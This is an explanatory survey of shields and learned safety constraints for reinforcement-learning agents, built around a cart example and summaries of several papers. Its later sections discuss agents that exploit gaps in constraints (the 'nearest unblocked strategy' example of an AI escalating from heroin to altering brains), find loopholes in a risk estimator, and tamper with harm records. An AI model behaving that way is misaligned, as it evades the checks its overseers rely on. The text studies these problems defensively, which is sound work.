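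When the probabilities are estimated from data, the shield also has to allow for estimation errors. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the possible outcomes of each action are known but their probabilities are not. Suppose the data show only that an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the higher figure and blocks the action. An *optimistic* shield uses the lower figure and allows it, which helps the agent collect data but may expose it to more risk than the limit permits.

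If no action is safe enough, the shield of Brorholt and colleagues allows the safest one and any that are nearly as safe. At (9,2), all three of the cart's actions lead onto the road with certainty, so this rule would allow speeding up as well as braking. An engineer should therefore also specify a fallback for these states, such as braking for a cart or landing for a drone.

### Learning the shield's model from traces

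In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that starts with no model. The agent must cross a gridworld with slippery tiles and reach a goal without falling into a pit. Its designers specify that pits are forbidden, but the shield has to learn from traces which actions lead into them.

The method repeats three steps.

1. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes, using the current shield. The first shield allows everything.
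2. A program learns a probabilistic model from all the traces so far. It arranges them in a tree, in which traces share a branch for as long as they agree, and then merges points with statistically similar continuations. The model records only the type of ground and which neighbouring tiles are pits.
3. Another program uses this model to compute a new shield, which looks two steps ahead.

The shield allows an action if its probability of avoiding a pit is at least 95% of the best action's probability. If the best action is 98% safe, for example, the shield allows any action that is at least 93.1% safe. It always allows the best action, however dangerous that action is.

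A shield that looks two steps ahead would not be enough, because it would let the cart speed up from (4,2) to (7,3). One that looks three steps ahead would keep the cart out of all four doomed states.

The learned model is also incomplete, since the agent has not tried every action in every state. During training, the method treats untried actions as leaving the agent's safety unchanged, because otherwise the shield would prevent exploration. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues propose treating untried actions as unsafe, which makes the shield cautious in the same way as a safe action model.

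Tappler and colleagues ran the method in 24 gridworlds, which had three layouts in eight sizes each. They trained agents for 30,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 30 times, with and without a shield.

- In the zigzag layout, the route to the goal passes close to pits. The shield made almost no difference in the three smallest grids. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents still failed to reach the goal consistently at the end of training.
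- In the layout with walls, the shield again helped only in the larger grids. In the largest, all 30 shielded agents had learned to reach the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents had not after 30,000.
- In the layout with slippery shortcuts, the shield hardly changed the reward or the number of violations at any size. The researchers suggest that the pits were further from the best routes, so agents found safe paths without help.

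These shields did not prevent early accidents. In the fourth zigzag grid, the agents' average score was initially about −100, the penalty for falling into a pit, so they were falling in consistently. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has to experience some violations before the method can learn what to block. Such violations are acceptable in a simulator, but a robot beside a real pit would need to start with a hand-written shield or a measured safety margin.

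### Barrier functions from demonstrations

Yang and Sibai tried to avoid needing accidents and labels by learning from safe demonstrations. Their method also requires the system's equations of motion and a *reference controller*, which pursues the same goal as the demonstrator but ignores safety.

The method uses inverse constraint learning to infer a constraint from how the demonstrator's behaviour differs from this controller's, then uses it to label simulated states as safe or unsafe. A neural network learns a barrier function, B, from these labels. Training penalises values of B that are too low in safe states or too high in unsafe ones. It also penalises actions that lead from one safe state to another but violate the barrier condition.

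To measure the effect of errors in the inferred constraint, Yang and Sibai trained a second barrier function with the true labels. The table shows the results in four simulated tasks, each of which required the system to reach a goal without entering the failure set. For the pendulum, entering the failure set means leaving a permitted range of angles and speeds.

| Task | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Successes, inferred labels | Successes, true labels |
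|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car with a fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor drone | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The drone crashed more than ten times as often with inferred labels as with true ones, so Yang and Sibai's description of the overall performance as comparable is reasonable only for the first three tasks. Part of the increase in crashes came from a training shortcut that searched a coarse grid of possible controls instead of retraining the barrier function in every round. Without the shortcut, training took about a quarter longer and the drone's collision rate fell to 9.3%. Two earlier methods for learning barrier functions from demonstrations did much worse, with drone collision rates of 65.7% and 75%.

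Even true labels did not eliminate collisions, because nobody had proved that the neural network satisfied the barrier condition everywhere. The theorem applies only to a valid barrier function, so a learned one can reduce accidents but cannot guarantee safety until someone verifies it.

Sparse demonstrations also caused false alarms. In the first task, most demonstrations passed close to the obstacle, so the inferred constraint forbade harmless regions further away. The results depended strongly on the threshold score above which the method labels a state unsafe. Yang and Sibai suggest trying several thresholds and keeping the one that performs best on validation data. If performance includes the collision rate, the engineer must already be able to recognise a collision, something the demonstrations were supposed to make unnecessary.

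### Shields that people can read

A learned shield may be a table with thousands of entries, which is hard for an engineer to check. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) convert such tables into *decision trees*. A person can then reach the shield's decision by answering a series of simple questions, such as whether the nearest car is less than 10 metres away.

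The first tree puts each state into one of four categories. The table shows how these categories apply to the cart when the shield allows no risk.

| Category | Meaning | Reachable cart states |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | the shield allows every action | 16 |
| Critical | the shield allows some actions | 10 |
| Dangerous | every action carries too much risk | 4 |
| Unsafe | the harm has already happened | those with x ≥ 10 |

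The cart's safe set includes the "safe" and "critical" states. A second tree shows which actions are allowed in a critical state and which action carries the least risk in a dangerous one. If someone asks why the shield blocks an action, the program shows the most likely ways that action could lead to harm. For example, in a gridworld with slippery ice and a risk limit of 7.5%, it explained why the agent could not move north by showing paths into a hole with a combined probability of 8%.

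The largest shield that Rieder and colleagues tested prevents collisions on a simulated three-lane highway and has a table of 232,216 entries. A single decision tree reduced this to 555 nodes. The two-level version needed a first tree of 57 nodes and second-level trees that averaged about 45 nodes each. In a simpler version where the car's speed was fixed, a single tree needed only 18 nodes, so splitting it into levels helped little.

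The trees reproduce the shield's decisions exactly, so this compression does not make the shield less safe. Their size depends partly on whether an engineer supplies useful questions, such as how far away the nearest hole is. Rieder and colleagues measured how understandable the trees are by counting their nodes and have not yet tested them with users.

A readable shield can help an engineer notice a policy regularity. The shield based on x ≤ 9 and v ≤ 2 never allows the cart to speed up from v = 2. This is a mistake only at (3,2), from which the cart could safely move to (6,3). One wrong entry is easy to miss in a large table, but in a tree the engineer would see a rule that forbids speeding up from v = 2 at every position, and could ask why it doesn't depend on the distance to the road.

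## Testing a learned constraint and revising it after change

An engineer may notice a rule that looks wrong by reading a learned constraint, but measuring how often the constraint fails requires a test. The test has to include situations that aren't in the log, because more data from the same source would only repeat the operator's habits.

### A test procedure

1. Give the agent tasks that nobody in the log performed, such as an urgent delivery. In a simulator, let each action that the constraint forbids go ahead, then brake as hard as possible. If the cart stops before the road, the alarm was false.
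2. Change how the environment behaves, one thing at a time. For example, weaken the brakes a little more in each round until the first miss, which shows how much wear the constraint tolerates.
3. Plant violations. Put the system in states known to be doomed, or order actions known to lead there, and check that the constraint forbids them.
4. Count misses, false alarms and dead ends separately.

Planted violations are necessary because unsafe actions are rare in ordinary use. If one action in 10,000 is unsafe, it takes about 600,000 actions to find 60 unsafe ones. If a constraint catches 60 independent planted violations out of 60, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 5%, but only for the kinds of violation the engineer thought to plant. In 2026, test environments that developers had assumed were isolated turned out not to be, so an engineer should check the isolation before planting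 anything harmful.

The separate counts matter because ranking constraints by accuracy alone can put them in the wrong order. The table shows results for three constraints on the 30 states that the cart can reach short of the road.

| Constraint | Misses | False alarms | Dead ends | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 9 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 26 of 30 |
| x ≤ 9, v ≤ 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 28 of 30 |
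| x ≤ 9, v ≤ 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 23 of 30 |

The last constraint is the least accurate, but it is the only one of the three that always keeps the cart off the road.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one action in 10,000 is unsafe, and a constraint misses 5% of unsafe actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are unsafe, and the constraint catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe actions. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real.

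Catching every unsafe action would raise the share of real alarms only to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. The engineer might not see the problem in a test where half the actions are unsafe, because 99% of the alarms there would be real. The engineer can use the test to measure the two error rates, but then has to recalculate the share of real alarms for the agent's actual working conditions.

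How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. If a shield responds by holding the cart's speed, 10,000 unnecessary corrections per million actions may do very little harm. If a person has to review every alarm for one minute, the work takes 168 hours, and a reviewer who has approved the last hundred alarms is likely to approve the next one.

Requiring a second check to flag an action as well can help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, both checks flag about 90 unsafe actions and 100 safe ones, so 47% of the joint alarms are real. But the share of unsafe actions missed rises from 5% to almost 10%. Two constraints learned from the same log will share many of their mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

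### Reading a violation

When a record contradicts what the learner inferred, there are at least four possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

| What happened | Explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The cart passed (6,3) and stopped at x = 9 | The limit v ≤ 2 was only a habit | Relax the limit |
| The log shows (2,3), but a second sensor shows speed 1 | A sensor is faulty | Repair the sensor and keep the limit |
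| The operator braked at (3,2), but the cart moved to (5,2) instead of (4,1) | The brakes have worn out | Correct the model and tighten the limit |
| The cart held its speed at (7,2) and ended up on the road | The act was dangerous | Keep the limit and enforce it |

Relaxing the constraint is right only in the first case. The elimination method would also relax it in the second and fourth, because it assumes that every recorded state is correct and safe. It would not detect the third case, because (3,2) and (5,2) are both ordinary states. Only a monitor that compares each step with the model's prediction would detect the worn brakes.

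An engineer can often distinguish the cases by comparing sensors, repeating the action somewhere harmless and following the trace to its end. When outcomes depend on chance, one safe outcome is weak evidence that the action is safe, because an action with a 10% risk of harm causes no harm nine times out of ten. Until the cause is clear, it is usually better to keep the limit and rely on a fallback such as braking.

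### Loosening a limit as evidence arrives

Even when a limit is too strict, someone has to decide how much evidence justifies relaxing it. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) start with a shield that assumes the worst and loosen it as measurements rule out the worst cases.

In one example, a train must stop before a fixed point on a track with unknown slopes. A train moving at speed v and slowing at rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. Suppose its brakes provide 1 m/s² on level track, but a downhill slope could reduce this by up to 0.5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the shield must reserve 400 metres. If measurements show that the slope reduces braking by at most 0.2 m/s² along the whole stretch, 250 metres are enough.

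Before the train runs, an expert proves that the shield is safe for every possible value of the bound on the slope. The proof must also show that tightening the bound never makes a safe state unsafe. While the train runs, the shield only has to insert the latest bound into a formula.

Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has some probability ε of being wrong. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the shield takes the average of n measurements and adds an allowance of zσ/√n, where z depends on ε. For an ε of one in a million, z is 4.75. With σ = 0.1 m/s², a single measurement needs an allowance of 0.475 m/s², while an average of 25 needs only 0.095. The slope may differ where the train made its earlier measurements, so the shield also adds an allowance for distance.

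The engineer sets an *error budget*, the total probability of failure acceptable for the whole run. Each statistical update uses up part of it. With a budget of one in a million, the shield can make 100 updates that each have a one in 100 million chance of being wrong. After that, it can make no more statistical updates and must rely on what it has already established.

The agent may choose which measurements to combine and how much of the budget to allocate to them, and it can learn to do this well. However, it has to choose without seeing the measured values, or it could pick the favourable ones. Suppose 20 independent measurements of the same slope each give an upper bound with a 5% chance of being too low. The lowest bound is too low if any of them is, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

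The shield also never reuses a measurement in a later control step. The train's position depends partly on the values the shield has already used, so if the agent selected old measurements again based on the train's new position, the selection would depend partly on their values.

Feng and colleagues prove that a run with error budget ε stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 − ε if the train starts in a state the shield can prove safe and the equations of motion and the noise description are correct.

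The tests covered four simulated tasks, one of them in two versions. Agents without a shield averaged between 94 and 987 crashes during training, depending on the task, while shielded agents never crashed. Most of the tests used a risk limit of one in ten million per episode, but they included far too few episodes to confirm it, so that figure depends on the proof.

Updating the bounds made the agents more effective. On the sloping tracks, the average score was 9.1 with updates and 5.8 without, compared with about 10 for agents with no shield. In another task, a robot had to cross a river at night without knowing where the bridge was. It learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. With updates disabled, it never learned to cross.

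This method does not cover brakes that wear out. If brake strength is the unknown quantity, the shield treats it as fixed and keeps the best bound it has found, so it would go on using measurements from when the brakes were new.

### Repairing assumptions that fail

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes how to revise a shield when its assumptions about the environment turn out to be false. One example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The original shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, every action breaks a rule, so the shield has no safe action to allow.

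Their system, RepairRL, checks the assumptions at every step. If one fails, it pauses the agent and repairs the shield as follows.

1. A program that learns logical rules weakens the assumption so that it permits what happened. For the mine, it can simply drop the assumption.
2. A solver checks whether any strategy can still satisfy all the rules. If one can, the solver builds a new shield.
3. If none can, the solver works out how the environment could force a violation, and the learning program weakens the rules to exclude that case. It repeats this until some strategy satisfies them all. In the mine, the first rule becomes "run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane".

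The repair guarantees that some strategy satisfies the new rules as long as the new assumptions hold, and that the agent is not in a dead end when it resumes. It doesn't guarantee that the new rules prevent harm. Logically, "run the pump even if there is methane" would have been an equally good repair. Georgescu and colleagues reject it because they assume that running the pump when methane is present is highly dangerous, so someone has to decide which rules matter most.

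Agents trained in a simulated mine where methane and high water never coincided were then tested in one where they could. An agent with a fixed shield enforcing both original rules complied in every training episode but in none of the test episodes. An agent whose rules were repaired complied in every test episode and received only slightly less reward. Compliance here meant following the repaired rules, which risk a flood rather than an explosion, so the value of the result depends on whether that was the right choice.

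The second test used Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. The shield was based on the assumption that the submarine used one unit of oxygen per step. The researchers broke this assumption by making the submarine use two units per step once its supply had fallen to 48 of its 64 units. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every test episode with the fixed shield and in none with the adaptive shield. However, its average reward with the adaptive shield was 59, compared with 225 in training.

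The researchers chose 48 units so that the submarine could still follow all the original rules. From the greatest depth, it needs 23 steps to surface, which use 46 units at the faster rate. If the change had come at 30 units, a submarine at that depth would have run out after 15 steps, whatever the repaired rules allowed. The cart has the same problem if its brakes first fail at (8,2).

RepairRL also assumes that sensor readings are correct. If a methane sensor gets stuck in the "on" position while the water is high, the system will treat this as a change in the mine and stop requiring the pump to run, and the mine may flood. Some assumptions can't be tested this way. For example, no finite record can disprove that the methane will eventually clear, so after a long wait the system can only warn an engineer.

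### Agents that find the gaps

The base-rate calculation treats unsafe actions as accidents, but an agent that searches for the most rewarding plan may find exactly the plans that the constraint fails to forbid. Suppose a constraint misses 5% of harmful plans, and the agent finds 100 harmful plans that would each earn more than any safe one. If the misses are independent, there is a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) that at least one of these plans gets past the constraint and the agent chooses a harmful plan.

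Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, call a similar problem *nearest unblocked strategy*. The article of that name on Arbital, a reference site about alignment, gives the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It then plans to use cocaine, and when they penalise all known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. After several more patches, it considers altering people's brains to produce their own opiates. Each patch blocks one plan but doesn't change the goal that made the plan attractive.

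Arbital gives three conditions under which to expect this: the agent chooses actions for their consequences, or searches in a similar way; the environment offers too many similar options for anyone to be sure they have described them all; and the designers have not been able to define completely what they value. The cart doesn't meet the second condition, because an engineer can check all 40 of its states. A program with internet access meets it, and could use a gap like AutoSpec's exception for package managers.

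Learned constraints can fail because they can only use the variables in the log. Suppose a cleaning robot learns from careful people to keep its arm away from vases. It might still knock vases over with its vacuum hose, which none of the demonstrators had, without violating the constraint on its arm.

The article recommends letting an AI act only within categories that people have actively approved, instead of allowing everything they have not forbidden. Safe action models and the closure of the safe examples already work this way, but they raise more false alarms. They do not protect against harm that depends on a variable nobody recorded.

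In the comments, a reader addressed as Paul argues that the problem is a reason to reject the design, since nobody sensible would build a system that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions. The reply is that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something over a large space of options, even if their designers try to avoid it. A shield around a reward-seeking agent is close to the design Paul rejects, so his objection does little to reduce the concern here.

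*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes that the AI should learn the general rule behind its patches. If people forbid a robot to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, it should infer that it must not break any vases. The post's harder question is whether an AI could infer "don't imprison small children" from rules such as "don't vacuum the cat".

A commenter suggests that this could work because "don't break vases" is simpler than a separate rule for each colour, and learning programs tend to learn simple rules. Another replies that the wrong rule is sometimes simpler. If people press a button to reward the AI, "get the button pressed" may be a simpler fit to the data than "do what people want". The post's author later commented that they no longer really agreed with it.

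### Bounding the worst plausible risk

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a learner keep many theories of how the world works, including what counts as harm, instead of committing to one rule. The learner would then reject an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a risk.

The method gives each theory a prior probability and updates it with Bayes' rule as data arrive. It then goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total probability of all theories up to and including it. It estimates the risk of an action as the highest risk that any of the kept theories predicts.

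Suppose there are three theories about the cart's brakes, and an agent wants to speed up.

| Theory | Probability | Risk of harm from speeding up |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes work | 90% | 0% |
| The brakes are worn | 9% | 30% |
| The brakes are about to fail | 1% | 100% |

The average risk is 3.7%, so a shield that used the average would allow the action under a 5% limit. With α = 5%, the method keeps the first two theories, estimates the risk at 30% and rejects the action. With α = 1%, it also keeps the third, and the estimate rises to 100%.

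Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the estimate. The proof doesn't require independent observations, so it also covers an agent whose behaviour changes as it learns. However, the proof assumes that the true theory is on the list from the start. If no theory on the list includes the vacuum hose, the estimate doesn't account for it.

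The required α can be very small. The experiment had 1,024 equally likely theories, so a δ of 5% requires an α below about 0.00005. The agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards. Any reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the most rewarding options were also the most dangerous.

With α close to 0, the method rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. In this experiment, the proven guarantee applied only when the agent was this restricted. With α close to 1, the method rejected very few actions, and explosions were frequent. For large α, it also usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. For intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging over the theories.

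Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems. Another is that calculating the probabilities exactly takes too much computation for realistic sets of theories, so a neural network would have to estimate them. The agent might then learn to find loopholes in the estimator, and the nearest unblocked strategy problem would recur there.

They also discuss an agent that tampers with the record of harm. As long as the recording works, the theories "this causes harm" and "this causes the record to show harm" predict the same data, so no amount of data can favour the first theory. With a small enough α, the method probably keeps both. If tampering itself counts as harm under the first theory, the method can then reject the agent's first attempt to tamper.

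### Verifying against an explicit world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or at least puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The shields for the cart follow the same pattern on a small scale.

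Verification partly addresses the nearest unblocked strategy problem. A verifier can cover every plan that the model can represent, including plans nobody has thought of, so the agent can't find a harmful plan that the proof left out. The agent can still find a plan that is harmful in reality but not in the model, or one whose harm the specification doesn't cover.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. Their first answer is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is correct but weakens quickly, falling to 37% after 1,000 steps when ε = 0.1%.

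Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, accurate models of the world must be possible. But people may not be able to check a model that exists inside a capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest allowing for a range of human behaviour and requiring the AI to be safe for all of it, which would again lead to more false alarms.

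Their third answer is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least makes those assumptions visible. This makes them easier to test and repair, as the mine pump example shows, but no more likely to be true.

The specification may be harder to obtain than the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Arbital uses the same example to show that a simple word can stand for something complex, since no short chemical description covers all poisons. Engineers already write specifications for narrow tasks, such as keeping a drone within a safe region. For a general assistant that must never give harmful advice, part of the specification would probably have to be learned, and a verifier that relied on it would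 miss any harmful advice the specification failed to cover.
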